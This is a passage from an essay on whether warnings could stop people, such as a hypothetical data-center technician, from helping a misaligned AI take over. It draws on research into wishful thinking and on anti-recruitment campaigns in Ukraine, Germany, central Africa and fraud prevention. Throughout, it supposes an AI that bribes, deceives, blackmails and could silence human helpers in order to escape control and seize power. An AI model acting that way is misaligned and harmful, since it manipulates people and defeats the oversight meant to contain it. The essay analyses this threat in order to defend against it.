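Suppose the warning has persuaded the technician that the evidence supports a chance of only 10%. If h is 3, M is 10 and λ is 5, the technician believes the chance is 0.1 + 3/20, or 25%. That is just above the 22% threshold from the earlier example, so the technician helps. Clearer evidence, with a λ of 20, would lower the belief to 16%, and the technician would refuse. Doubling M, the cost of error, to 20 while leaving λ at 5 would lower the belief to 20%, just below the threshold, so the technician would also refuse.

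In a takeover, every term in the formula favors self-deception. The technician can enjoy hoping for a reward every day of the wait, while any disappointment comes only once, at the end, and someone who discounts the future gives it little weight. Nothing that happens in the meantime will prove the technician wrong. And since no AI has ever taken over, there is no record of how one treated its helpers afterward. The model therefore predicts a good deal of self-deception, even in someone who fully understood the warning at first.

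But Engelmann and colleagues' own results contradict part of the model, because people did not seem to weigh comfort against accuracy. Raising the bonus for a correct answer by a factor of up to 200 made people take longer and report concentrating harder, but in the first three experiments it did not make them less biased. Increasing the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 did not significantly increase the bias either.

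Clearer evidence reduced the bias in all four experiments that varied clarity. With shocks, the bias was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Higher bonuses reduced the bias only in the dot experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The reduction appeared among people who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias.

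Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a revised version in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how unclear the evidence is. In that version, telling the technician how much is at stake would help only if it led the technician to look more closely and there was something to find.

The technician can't check how a future takeover would turn out, but can check parts of the bargain now by asking who would make the AI pay, which court would hear the complaint, and what the technician would still have that the AI needed. Because these questions have definite answers, a warning built on them would leave less room for wishful thinking than a general statement that AIs can't be trusted. This is an inference from experiments with stripes and dots, and Engelmann and colleagues say the effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to particular applications.

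Some people will resist the warning more than others, whatever it says. Participants' bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, so wishful thinking appears to be a fairly stable trait. An AI that could ask thirty technicians for help would need to persuade only those most prone to wishful thinking.

### The recruit who expects to be the exception

A technician can accept that AIs will cheat their helpers and still expect to be an exception. The technician might think "It likes me" or "I did more for it than anyone else." Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 students how likely they were to experience 42 events compared with their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the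 bad ones, so at least some of them must have been wrong.

Later researchers have often found the same pattern of answers, but they disagree about what it means. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that most people really are below the average risk for a rare misfortune. If a disease will strike 5 people in 100, the average risk is 5%, and the 95 who will stay healthy would be correct to call their own risk lower. Harris and colleagues (2017) used methods that avoided this problem and found no sign that people's wishes distorted their comparisons.

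Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2011 that people revise estimates of their own risks more after good news than after bad. This bias would be a serious obstacle for any warning, but Engelmann and colleagues note that critics have since shown how unbiased updating could produce the same data.

Harris and Hahn's objection would not apply to recruits who expected to be the exception. If an AI cheated 95 helpers in 100, most helpers would face an above-average risk, and a majority who thought theirs was below average would be wrong. But there is less reason to expect most helpers to think this, because Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus (2004) found that people are too optimistic about rare misfortunes and too pessimistic about common ones. When comparing themselves with others, people seem to think mainly about their own chances, so if a misfortune is common, they consider it likely for themselves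 and forget that it is equally likely for others.

The warning could therefore deter more people if they think of betrayal as the normal result rather than an occasional accident. A recruit who reads "Some helpers may not be paid" can expect to be one of the lucky ones. The warning can't honestly give a rate of betrayal, because nobody knows one, but it can say that no helper could make the AI pay, however useful or well liked they had been.

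Weinstein's second experiment suggests another answer to "I would be different". Students listed the reasons why their own chances were good or bad, and other students read the lists. The readers became significantly less optimistic about their own advantage, though some optimism remained. Presumably they had not realized that other people had good reasons too. A warning could reduce recruits' optimism in the same way by listing what they are likely to tell themselves and pointing out that an AI can tell thousands of people at once that each of them is special.

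Such a message might still fail. In four studies, Weinstein and William Klein (1995) tried several ways of reducing people's optimism about health risks, including having them read about risk factors, and none of the studies succeeded. A recruit may also have a better argument for being an exception than a student comparing health risks does. The only technician with access to a rack is different from other people, but the AI needs that access only until the technician connects the cable.

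### After the first small favor

The last form of self-deception begins after the recruit has helped the AI. Suppose the technician has told the AI which nights the guard is away. They are now uncomfortable about what they did, and one way to justify it to themselves is to decide that the AI is trustworthy and its plans are harmless. The theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people change their beliefs to fit what they have already done.

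Robert Knox and James Inkster observed something similar at a Canadian racetrack. For *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968), they asked people to rate their horse's chances on a seven-point scale. People about to place a $2 bet gave an average of about 3.5, and those who had just placed one gave about 4.8, though betting had taught them nothing new about the horse. But Knox and Inkster questioned different people before and after betting, and they measured confidence only within seconds of the bet.

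Newer evidence gives reason for caution about the theory behind this result. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic dissonance experiment in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. They had students write an essay in favor of a policy the students opposed, stressing to some that this was voluntary and simply assigning the task to others. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose freely will change their minds more, because they have more to justify. The two groups changed about equally. Both became more favorable to the policy than students who wrote on a neutral topic, so writing the essay does seem to shift opinions, but perhaps because it makes people think of reasons for the policy rather than because they need to justify their choice.

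Small favors can also lead to larger ones. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yards. Fewer than 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later studies have generally found much smaller effects. Unlike displaying a road sign, each favor a technician does for the AI gives it something it could reveal to the employer, and fear of that could keep the technician helping without any change of belief.

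Whatever the mechanism, a warning is likely to work better before the technician does the AI a first favor than after. Once the technician has helped, accepting the warning means admitting to having betrayed an employer for nothing. Some fraud victims keep paying after a warning for what may be the same reason. An early warning would also reach people before they worried about disappointing a particular AI or hoped for a fortune, although present bias could still change their minds when the time came to decide.

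For someone who has already helped the AI, the warning would need to offer a way out as well as a reason to stop. If the technician were certain to be fired for reporting the AI after doing it a small favor, they would have a strong motive to keep believing in the reward. An employer could weaken that motive by promising leniency to people who came forward early, and a court could enforce that promise.

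## Warnings to recruits of spies, saboteurs and armed groups

Governments already warn people about human recruiters who discard their helpers. Ukraine's warnings are the closest parallel to the technician's case, because Russian intelligence officers hired teenagers there online to plant bombs and then blew some of them up. Germany runs a milder campaign against the same recruiters. Neither government's figures show how many people its warnings deterred. Better evidence comes from central Africa, where economists measured how radio messages affected desertion from a rebel group. However, those messages were more about offering fighters a way home than warning them of betrayal.

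### How Russian handlers used Ukrainian teenagers

Recruitment usually starts with a message from a stranger on a social network, most often Telegram. In LB.ua's *Olena Semykina*, an adviser to the acting head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) describes typical jobs for a 14- to 16-year-old, such as photographing a building or carrying a package that turns out to contain a bomb. Recruiters promise $100 to $1,000, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UNN's *Ukrainian teenagers for Russian sabotage*.

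Ukrainian prosecutors name money as a main motive for minors who are recruited, along with blackmail and threats, according to InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026). Teenagers who face bullying, poverty or trouble at home are especially vulnerable. Some handlers tell them that courts cannot punish people their age, although criminal liability for certain crimes in Ukraine starts at 14. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's security service is teaching teenagers how to avoid recruitment* describes handlers who use an early, small job to blackmail recruits into a more serious one.

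In March 2025, two friends aged 15 and 17 took such a job in Ivano-Frankivsk, a city in western Ukraine. They had answered a Telegram advertisement that promised $1,700, according to TVP World's *Russia blows up two Ukrainian teens recruited for terror attack*, and their handler sent them money to rent an apartment near the railway station. There, the SSU says, they built two bombs with remote detonators, disguised as thermoses and filled with metal nuts. On the evening of March 11, they set out to plant one of them. The handler tracked them by GPS and detonated both bombs at once while they were on the way, one in their bag and the other in the apartment.

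The 17-year-old died on the spot. The 15-year-old survived, and Semykina later said that he had lost both legs. Two passers-by were also hurt. The SSU prepared charges against the survivor that can carry a life sentence. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) swaps the boys' ages, but the SSU's announcement and Denisova's *Russian intelligence recruited teenagers for terrorist attack in western Ukraine* both report that the older boy died.

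Both boys knew they were making bombs and did it for the money, so they were opportunistic helpers in the sense used here, but some other victims were not. On February 14, a 42-year-old woman traveled to Mykolaiv with a backpack she believed contained cash for a local resident. When she came near a group of soldiers, the handlers set off a bomb in the backpack, killing her and three soldiers. The SSU arrested four teenagers who had built the bomb and were at home waiting for their payment.

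Handlers killed at least three more recruits that February. According to the SSU, a 15-year-old courier took a taxi to a National Guard unit in the Kharkiv region and died there with the soldier who came to collect his parcel. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* also reports the deaths of a man at a recruitment center in Kamianets-Podilskyi and a 21-year-old in Rivne, whose handlers watched him through his phone's camera before they detonated his bomb.

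The SSU says the killings remove a witness and save the handlers the payment. This is a clear example of the commitment problem. Once the bomb is in place, the recruit has nothing more to offer the handlers, can still talk to the police, and cannot make them pay.

In one respect, the handlers behaved worse than the theory would predict. They still needed new recruits, so they had a reason to protect their reputation, just as an AI that still depended on human workers would have a reason to be seen keeping its promises, but this evidently did not stop them from betraying recruits. A teenager who gets a message from an unfamiliar account cannot connect it to a death in another city, so the handlers could probably betray one recruit without frightening off the next. An AI could hide its record just as easily by changing its name. A public warning can tell potential recruits about the connection,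 and the SSU began issuing such warnings in February 2025.

### What the SSU told potential recruits

The SSU's campaign is called "Burn the FSB-man", after Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). It began in December 2024 with a Telegram chatbot that let people report a recruiter in a few clicks. At first, the SSU warned people that setting fire to army vehicles and recruitment centers would get them a prison term rather than money.

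The message about betrayal came after the first bombings. NV's *FSB's deadly plot* (2025) reports a February 6 warning that if a stranger offers you money to "just deliver a package" to a recruitment center or police station, "know that they intend to kill you." UNN's *Don't burn your own, "burn" the enemy* quotes the SSU as telling people not to fall for Russian promises. The boys in Ivano-Frankivsk carried their bomb through the city about five weeks after the February 6 warning. It is unclear whether they had heard it, so their case shows only that publishing the warning did not end the practice.

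Warning recruits that their handler might kill them is stronger than warning them that they might not be paid, because a recruit who is killed loses everything, rather than just wasting their effort and taking a risk for nothing. On the scale used earlier, where a person's current life is worth 100 points and each doubling of wealth adds about 10, a promise of $1,700 is worth roughly 14 points to a teenager with $1,000. A one-in-eight chance of dying would cancel that gain even if the handlers always paid the survivors.

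The SSU has mixed this message with others. In a lecture at a Kyiv school, its spokesman told students that anyone who took the "easy money" would either die in an explosion, be maimed or go to prison. A teacher with a following on TikTok then told them that they were on the side of truth and that the enemy wanted to take away their childhood. The SSU reports that the boxer Oleksandr Usyk opened a nationwide online lesson by urging participants to stay true to their homeland. The SSU's *'Burn the FSB-man'* describes a video about the certainty of punishment, which the agency made with a well-known film director.

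The campaign also used billboards, text messages and screens on public transport, but Semykina doubts that ordinary media can reach teenagers and calls it an illusion to think that they watch the news. Officers therefore went to schools and handed out phone numbers that students could call at any hour. A few days after one of these visits in the Ternopil region, a student reported a recruiter to a police officer she could now contact. Semykina says the report prevented a crime and identified the handler. The case suggests that a visit can lead someone who might have refused silently to report the recruiter, but it does not show whether the student would otherwise have accepted.

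The SSU and the police have also given awards to teenagers who reported recruiters, first to two from Kryvyi Rih and then to four more from the Dnipropetrovsk and Cherkasy regions. One of the four was a 16-year-old from a town near the front. An FSB recruiter had offered him quick money to burn down cell towers and an army depot and sent him instructions for making the fuel, but he went to the police.

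Unlike a warning alone, an award gives a recruit something to gain from refusing. It also encourages people to report recruitment attempts, and such reports could end an AI's search for a willing technician. But the SSU chose these teenagers because they had reported, so their stories don't show how many people reported because of an award.

In 2026 the SSU changed its main message. The SSU's *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'* (2026) describes how recruiters now commonly pose as employers, volunteers, police officers or people looking for a date. The SSU (2026) had uncovered dozens of attempts that year in which recruiters claimed to be from the SSU. *Russia is attempting to recruit Ukrainians by posing as SSU* (2026) describes how these recruiters send people forged court papers, accuse them of an invented crime, and offer to drop the case in exchange for a task. In October,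 24 Канал's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ, заставили подростков совершить диверсии* (2026) reported the arrest of a 17-year-old whom handlers had blackmailed into setting fire to a logistics company's trucks.

These recruits are deceived or coerced, so warning them about broken promises would do little to deter them. Semykina recalls an army pensioner who could not believe, even after his arrest, that he had not been working for the SSU. New Lines Magazine reports that a 14-year-old girl in Ternopil turned down recruiters' money but built a bomb for them after they hacked her phone and threatened to publish intimate photographs.

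Recruiters may have shifted toward disguise and blackmail because fewer people were accepting plain offers of money, which would be a partial success for the campaign. But they had used blackmail earlier as well, and they may simply have found that impersonating the police worked better. They did respond to the chatbot directly, by creating fake copies of it, which suggests that they considered the reports a nuisance.

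### What the Ukrainian figures measure

Officials have released running totals at various times. Some count people whom the authorities identified or detained, and others count people whom Russia recruited.

| Date | Reports to the chatbot | People identified, detained or recruited since 2024 | Share under 18 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | almost 2,300 | 497 | – | SSU |
| April 2025 | over 5,000 | over 600 | about 22% | Euromaidan Press, Kyiv Independent |
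| Mid-2025 | – | over 700 | about 25% | UNN |
| February 2026 | over 18,000 | – | – | LB.ua |
| November 2026 | – | about 1,380 | 26.4% | InternetUA |

The last total is inferred from figures the SSU gave Radio Svoboda, in which 365 minors made up almost 26.4% of all recruits.

The total number of reports rose from 2,300 to 18,000, but the monthly rate hardly changed. The chatbot received about 1,300 reports a month both in its first two months and between April 2025 and February 2026. If recruiters approached 10,000 people a month, 13% of them were reporting it, but if recruiters approached only 4,000, about a third were. The steady rate could therefore mean that the campaign changed nothing, or that it made people much more willing to report while recruiters approached fewer people.

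Arrest numbers are just as ambiguous, because a rise could mean that more people took the money or that the police got better at catching those who did. In early 2025 the SSU said it had found the perpetrator in every case. In 2026 it reported more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism, of which it and the police had solved 249, or at most 83%. Attacks continued on a large scale after more than a year of warnings, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the warnings.

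These totals do not include people who would have taken the job but remembered the warning and deleted the message. We also cannot divide the 18,000 reports by the 1,380 recruits to find how many people refuse for each one who accepts, because several people may report the same account, and many of those who report would never have agreed.

Much of the campaign targeted schools, so if it had worked especially well there, minors should have become a smaller share of recruits. Subtracting the mid-2025 figures from those of November 2026 leaves about 190 minors among 680 later recruits, or 28%, slightly more than the 25% before. This is weak evidence against a large effect on teenagers, because the two totals may cover different crimes, recruiters may have turned more to the young, and adults saw the billboards too. Ukrainian police also said in mid-2025 that they were seeing fewer children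 recruited.

Semykina says that officers began with a limited number of schools in each region. The SSU could have learned more about whether the lectures worked by choosing those schools by lottery and comparing later arrests among their students with arrests at other schools. Ukraine has over 12,000 schools and has recorded roughly 120 recruited minors a year. If half of the schools had received a lecture and it had halved recruitment there, about 30 recruits a year would have come from those schools and 60 from the rest, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The nationwide online lesson later reached all schools, which left none for comparison.

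Even if recruitment clearly fell, it would be unclear which message was responsible, because Ukrainian students heard about prison, betrayal, the bombings and patriotism, often within the same hour. In the technician's calculation, warnings about prison raise the expected punishment, warnings about betrayal lower the expected chance of payment, warnings about the bombings raise the immediate danger, and patriotic messages appeal to concern for other people.

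### Germany's "disposable agents"

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the country's three intelligence services launched their own campaign on September 2, 2025, called "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"). The BKA (2025) said Russian services were probably behind a growing number of attempts to recruit people on social media. The recruits are untrained, often don't know whom they work for, and sometimes work for very little money. The campaign aimed to get people to ignore such offers and report them.

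The German authorities convey the risk of betrayal with the word "disposable". Newsday quotes the police as saying that recruits are "used" and then "thrown away", alongside a reminder that sabotage can bring five years in prison and espionage ten. Being thrown away means something different here than in Ukraine, because the German authorities do not claim that handlers kill their recruits or cheat them of their pay. A recruit may well get the money and then face trial alone while the handler stays safely abroad, so the warning can be true even if the recruiter keeps every promise.

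In May 2026 members of parliament from the AfD, an opposition party, asked the government how large the problem was and whether the campaign worked. The answers, in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026), contain almost no numbers. The government refused to say, even in classified form, how many recruitment attempts it knew of, because that could expose its intelligence methods. It could not give the number of federal investigations, because prosecutors do not mark cases as involving disposable agents and would have to search a very large number of files by hand. It also said the damage was impossible to quantify.

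The government said the campaign had received public attention "and thereby reached its goal". But its stated purpose was to make people refuse and report, and the government offered no evidence that they did. In June 2026, Germany's federal prosecutor warned that Russia was recruiting more and more disposable agents, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Gefahr durch Wegwerf-Agenten* (2026).

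The first German trial of suspected disposable agents ended in August 2026 and may have weakened the warning about prison. The journalist Flade (2026), in *Die Justiz und die „Wegwerf-Agenten“*, describes the case of three Ukrainians whom prosecutors accused of mailing parcels with GPS trackers to scout routes for later firebombs. The court in Stuttgart sentenced one man to a year and three months, which he had already served while awaiting extradition and trial. It acquitted the other two, who had received no money, because it was not convinced that they knew they were working for a Russian state body or knew of any plan for arson.

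Flade points out that courts elsewhere in Europe have often imposed long sentences. In Germany, a law that took effect in April 2026 raised the normal penalty for working for a foreign intelligence service. But the threat of punishment depends on courts being able to establish what the recruit knew. An AI that split a job into harmless-looking pieces, as human handlers do, would make that difficult. The warning that the recruiter will not look after its helpers does not depend on the courts.

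### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

The strongest evidence that a message can draw people away from a dangerous group comes from a study of the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). This rebel group began in Uganda, spread across central Africa, and became notorious for abducting children and making them fight. FM stations in the region broadcast messages urging its members to leave.

Comparing places with and without these broadcasts would be misleading, because broadcasters may choose areas where the fighting is worst or where many rebels are already leaving. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) solves this problem by using differences in reception caused by hills. High ground blocks FM signals, so of two areas equally far from a transmitter, one may receive the messages clearly and the other may not, for reasons unrelated to the war. Armand and colleagues also divided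 the region into a grid and followed each square over time, which removes the influence of a place's permanent features.

They found that the messages increased defections and reduced deaths, attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces. This is much stronger evidence than anything from Ukraine or Germany, because it concerns what people did rather than what they said, and deserters could expect no mercy if the LRA caught them. It also shows that some members of an armed group will listen to broadcasts from the other side.

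The content of the messages makes the result less relevant to the technician. Ross stresses in *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict* that the messages encouraged rebels to surrender, go home, rejoin their communities and receive amnesty. Their main point was not that the LRA's leaders would break their promises. Many listeners had never been promised anything, because the LRA had abducted them. They did not need a warning about how the group treated its members, but they may well have needed to hear that it was safe to leave.

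The study is about people leaving a group they had already joined, but the technician who has not yet replied to the AI has not started helping it. The study is therefore better evidence for promising leniency to people who have already helped an AI than for the warning.

The economic findings do bear on opportunists. In a summary for the American Economic Association, Armand says the strength of the results was a surprise. The broadcasts worked better when local cotton prices were high and worse when local peanut prices were high, though Armand and colleagues could not determine exactly why the two crops had opposite effects. The pattern suggests that the same message can have a large or small effect depending on how else listeners could make a living and how much there is to steal.

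A working-paper version of *The Reach of Radio* found that the LRA also adapted, looting more as it lost members. The first version, *The Reach of Radio* (2017), reported more abductions as well, and explained some of the looting as a way to reward new and existing members. When its promises no longer kept members, the LRA thus turned to force and to goods it could hand out immediately. An AI that lost recruits because of the warning could likewise turn to threats and advance payment.

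### Former members of the Islamic State

Campaigns against the Islamic State have used testimony from people who joined and regretted it, a kind of evidence that would suit the warning well. Peter Neumann collected the public statements of 58 defectors in *Victims, Perpetrators, Assets* (2015). Most of their complaints were that the group fought other Sunni Muslims instead of the Syrian government, committed atrocities against Sunnis, and was corrupt. But some had joined for selfish reasons and complained that they never got the cars and luxury goods recruiters had promised them.

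Those last defectors closely resemble an AI's opportunistic helpers. Their cases show that a recruiter's broken promises can turn helpers against it, but not that hearing about broken promises deters others. People who defect and speak publicly are also an unusual group. Some had reason to fear prosecution and may have exaggerated their disappointment.

Studies of audiences are less encouraging. *Counter-Narratives for the Prevention of Violent Radicalisation* (Sarah Carthy and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments with messages that challenge extremist stories. The messages changed some attitudes linked to radicalization, such as hostility toward other groups, but had no clear effect on people's intention to act violently. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS? Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience* (Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues, 2020) found that such messages reduced support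 overall but did not reduce it among the people most at risk.

A similar gap would be serious for a warning about AI, because a poll might show that the warning had made the public much more suspicious of an AI's promises even though it had not changed the minds of the few people prepared to help one. However, most of this research concerns people attracted by a cause. The results are probably about right for them, but may be too pessimistic about people who want only money, who have no identity to defend when a message attacks the recruiter.

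### Warning people about a betrayal that has not happened

The SSU can cite the dead boy in Ivano-Frankivsk, and campaigns against the Islamic State can show a defector on camera. People warning about a misaligned AI have no such example, because no AI has taken over and betrayed its helpers.

Suppose a recruit has no idea how often a recruiter pays, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n known betrayals and no known payments, the expected chance of payment is 1/(n + 2). That is 50% before any known cases and about 14% after the five deaths of early 2025. The technician in the main worked example would help if the chance of payment was above 22%, so five reported betrayals would be enough to change the decision. For an AI's promise to pay after a takeover, n is still zero, so a warning has to rely entirely on the argument that nobody could make the AI pay.

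The calculation overstates what the Ukrainian record proves. The SSU publicizes the deaths of recruits, while recruits who get paid have good reason to keep quiet. Handlers also killed only a small fraction of the roughly 1,380 people they recruited, many of whom set fires rather than carried bombs. But people tend to judge by the cases they hear about, so a campaign with names, places and dates has an advantage over one with only an argument.

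Campaigners could use the Ukrainian story to illustrate that argument, but a careful listener might object that a victorious AI would have weaker reasons to betray its helpers. The handlers wanted to save money and silence a witness, while an AI that controlled the world would have little need to save money and no need to silence witnesses.

The objection does not apply before the takeover. When the technician connects the cable, the AI still has a lot to hide, and the technician can expose it with one phone call. If the AI had any means of silencing the technician, it would have the same motive to do so as the handlers in Ivano-Frankivsk, long before it was due to pay the promised fortune.

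## Warnings to fraud victims and would-be migrants

Researchers have tried to count how many fraud victims and would-be migrants heeded a warning, though nobody made such a count for Ukrainians approached by Russian handlers. Some fraud victims send money to a stranger who promises love, an inheritance or a large return. Some young West Africans set out across the Sahara and the Mediterranean, often with overly optimistic expectations of the journey and of life in Europe. Police, banks and aid agencies warn both groups that the promised gain probably won't arrive, and several studies recorded what people did after being warned.

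### Letters to people already sending money

In Western Australia, police search records of international transfers for apparent fraud victims sending money to Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Togo or Sierra Leone. The state's consumer protection agency then writes to explain the suspicion and urge them to stop. *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim*, an article in The Conversation by the fraud researcher Cassandra Cross, reports early results from this scheme, called Project Sunbird. The agency sent 1,969 first letters between March 2013 and July 2014. In the three months after their letter, 66% of recipients stopped sending money to the five countries and another 14% sent less. Those who carried on could get a second, more detailed letter, after which 44% stopped and 33% cut back. If everyone who carried on got the second letter, about 81% had stopped by the end and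 about 8% were sending as much as before.

Later results were similar. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* reports that 64% stopped sending money in 2014 and 72% in 2015. Australia's national consumer regulator sent 1,500 letters of its own, and about 60% of recipients stopped for at least six weeks, according to Computerworld's *ACCC intervenes to stop scam victims sending money overseas*.

These are large numbers, but there was no comparison group that received no letters. Some recipients would have stopped anyway because they had run out of money or grown suspicious, and some were probably never victims. If half of all recipients would have stopped within three months without a letter, the letters account for only 16 of the 66 percentage points. Cross adds that some may have started sending money to other countries. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre reports that the total sent for romance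 and investment fraud fell by 26% in 2015, much less than the share of recipients who stopped would suggest. New victims or a few people who kept sending large sums could explain the gap.

Some victims needed more than a letter to be convinced. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* describes detectives preparing to visit 20 people in one town who had sent a total of $76,684 to Africa. One woman, whose story appears on WA ScamNet, accepted that she had been cheated only after a letter and a visit from a detective. Her supposed boyfriend had threatened to kill himself if she stopped paying. Another victim sent the fraudsters at least $200,000 of other people's money, and kept collecting it after giving a court-enforceable undertaking to stop. A recruit who firmly believed that an AI would reward them might likewise bring in colleagues.

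### Warnings before the next approach

The Sunbird letters reached people in the middle of a fraud, but the technician has not yet replied to the AI. Trials that warned people before a new fraud attempt are therefore closer to the technician's situation. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) reviews two American ones. In the first, from 2003, volunteers phoned 119 people whose names were on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. They warned some about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about TV shows. Within five days, callers tried a fake sales pitch on everyone, and people who had heard the warning were significantly less likely to fall for it.

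The second trial, by Scheibe and colleagues (2014), involved 895 past fraud victims. Volunteers warned some of them about the scam the researchers planned to imitate, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about TV. Two or four weeks later, a caller told them that they qualified for a federal grant and offered, for a $279 fee, to help them apply. The caller asked them only to agree to receive a package with an invoice, not to pay on the spot.

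Warning people about the same scam or a different one made them less likely to agree without hesitation, according to Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked at two weeks and not at four. The warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, but it mostly turned ready agreement into skeptical agreement. That would be little use against an AI, since a technician who doubts the reward but connects the cable anyway has still helped the AI.

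Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,976 US adults to watch a three-minute video about investment fraud, read the same material as text, or get nothing. The lesson covered five common techniques, including promises of enormous returns and false urgency. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one legitimate one.

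Willingness to invest in the frauds averaged 5.4 without the lesson and between 3.0 and 3.2 with it, a fall of about 40%. Interest in the legitimate offer fell much less, so the lesson had not just made people wary of all investments. Six months later, however, people who had seen the lesson once were no warier of fraud than people who had never seen it. Half of the people who got the lesson had also been assigned a reminder after three months, and they were still about 10% less willing to invest in the frauds than the untaught group. Even then, every group was more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate investments.

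The reminder made almost no difference to the third of participants with the lowest scores on cognitive tests, who most needed help. Six months later, those in this group who had only read the text rated their own chance of losing money in the frauds lower than similar people who had read nothing rated theirs. Burke and colleagues measured stated interest with no money at stake, so the effect on real investments could be smaller. The effect of a single campaign about AI promises could well have worn off before an AI wrote to the technician.

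### Warnings from banks

In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord sent clients over 40 a short message through its online portal. It told them to hang up on anyone who asked for personal details or log-on codes, even if the caller claimed to be from the police or the bank. Jensen and colleagues treated the age limit as a natural experiment. They compared fraud among clients above and below the limit in the six months before and after the message, and looked separately at clients close to it.

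The researchers found no significant effect, even though 149 of the 247 fraud cases in their data were phone frauds roughly like the one the message described. With so few victims, they could have missed a modest benefit, and many clients may never have read the message. One of the bank's anti-fraud experts also found it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from the bank. Ukraine's security service has the same difficulty now that recruiters pose as its officers.

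People are less likely to miss a warning that appears during the payment itself, but they can still easily dismiss it. In interviews with scam victims for *Mental States*, 53% recalled a warning from the payment platform and 35% had skipped it. Some thought it was a general notice that didn't concern them, or a bug. About 12% asked the scammer what it meant. That would be only two people, since the percentages fit a sample of 17, but the technician could just as easily ask the AI about a warning.

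Australian banks now check the payee's details before a transfer and alert the customer if something looks wrong. Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* reports that scam losses among one bank's customers fell 43% in a year. But several other anti-scam measures began at around the same time and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the alerts contributed. A randomized trial by the City of London Police and the University of Cambridge should provide better evidence on how to deliver prevention advice to fraud victims. It was due to finish in March 2026, but College of Policing's *Fraud victim crime prevention RCT* still listed it as ongoing that June.

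### Returned migrants as messengers

Migration campaigns offer a harder test, because the listener has to give up a hope rather than stop paying. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, has used returned migrants as messengers because it believes young people will trust someone who made the journey more than they would trust an official. IOM's *Migrants as Messengers* describes the agency's events in Dakar, Senegal, where staff showed videos of returnees telling their stories and returnees then took questions.

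Tjaden and Dunsch (2021) evaluated these events with a randomized trial. Three months later, people assigned to the events felt better informed, saw the journey as riskier and were less likely to intend to migrate without legal permission, though their factual knowledge had hardly changed. Tjaden and Dunsch suggest the events may have had these effects because participants trusted and identified with the speakers. Nobody followed the participants long enough to see who left.

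Other tests of personal stories had less consistent results. *Can Information and Alternatives to Irregular Migration Reduce “Backway” Migration* (Bah, Batista and colleagues, 2023) summarizes two. In Guinea, film screenings and discussions run by IOM changed awareness and intentions in the first few months. In rural Mali, documentaries about migrants' successes and failures did not change people's hopes of migrating.

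A campaign about AI has no returnees. The nearest equivalent might be someone who did a series of errands for an AI and then lost a job or went to court over the last errand. That person could describe the danger of helping but wouldn't know whether a victorious AI keeps its promises.

### Who actually left

Bah and colleagues measured departures as well as intentions. They randomly divided 391 Gambian settlements, with 3,641 young men in the study, into four groups. In one group, the men saw a video in which Gambians who had tried the "backway", the overland route to the Mediterranean, described deaths, kidnappings and deportations. Men in two other groups saw the same video and also got an alternative, which was help moving to Dakar in one group and free vocational training in the other. Men in the last group watched a video about breastfeeding.

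The migration video slightly improved knowledge but did not clearly change beliefs about the risks, which were hard to measure because many participants struggled with the questions. A quarter gave a higher chance of dying on the way to Europe than of failing to get there. Eighteen months later, 42% of the comparison group said they would consider the backway, compared with about 37% of those who had seen only the video. There was no significant effect on attempts, but there were few attempts to prevent. Only 1.1% of the comparison group had tried the journey, when the researchers had expected about 7%, because stricter asylum decisions and then the pandemic had already kept most people at home.

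The offer of training did more to change intentions. It reduced the share who would consider the backway by 9 percentage points, although only 12% of those who got the offer started a course. Both alternatives also raised the share of men living in Senegal at the end of the study from 1.6% to about 4%. People may find it easier to give up a dangerous plan when they have another option. A reward for reporting the AI could give the technician one, much like the awards that Ukraine gives teenagers.

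The most informative trial for the technician took place in 160 high schools in Conakry, Guinea. *Informing Risky Migration* (Battiston, Corno and La Ferrara, 2024) tested a single session of statistics and filmed testimony from West Africans who had reached Italy. The session covered the dangers of the journey in one group of schools, how few migrants find work or get asylum in another, and both in a third. A fourth group got no session. The researchers asked students about their beliefs and intentions a month later. After a year, they traced 99.6% of the original 7,295 students through school visits, phone calls, relatives and classmates.

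| Subject of the session | Expected chance of dying at sea | Expected chance of finding a job | Wish to migrate | Left Guinea within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
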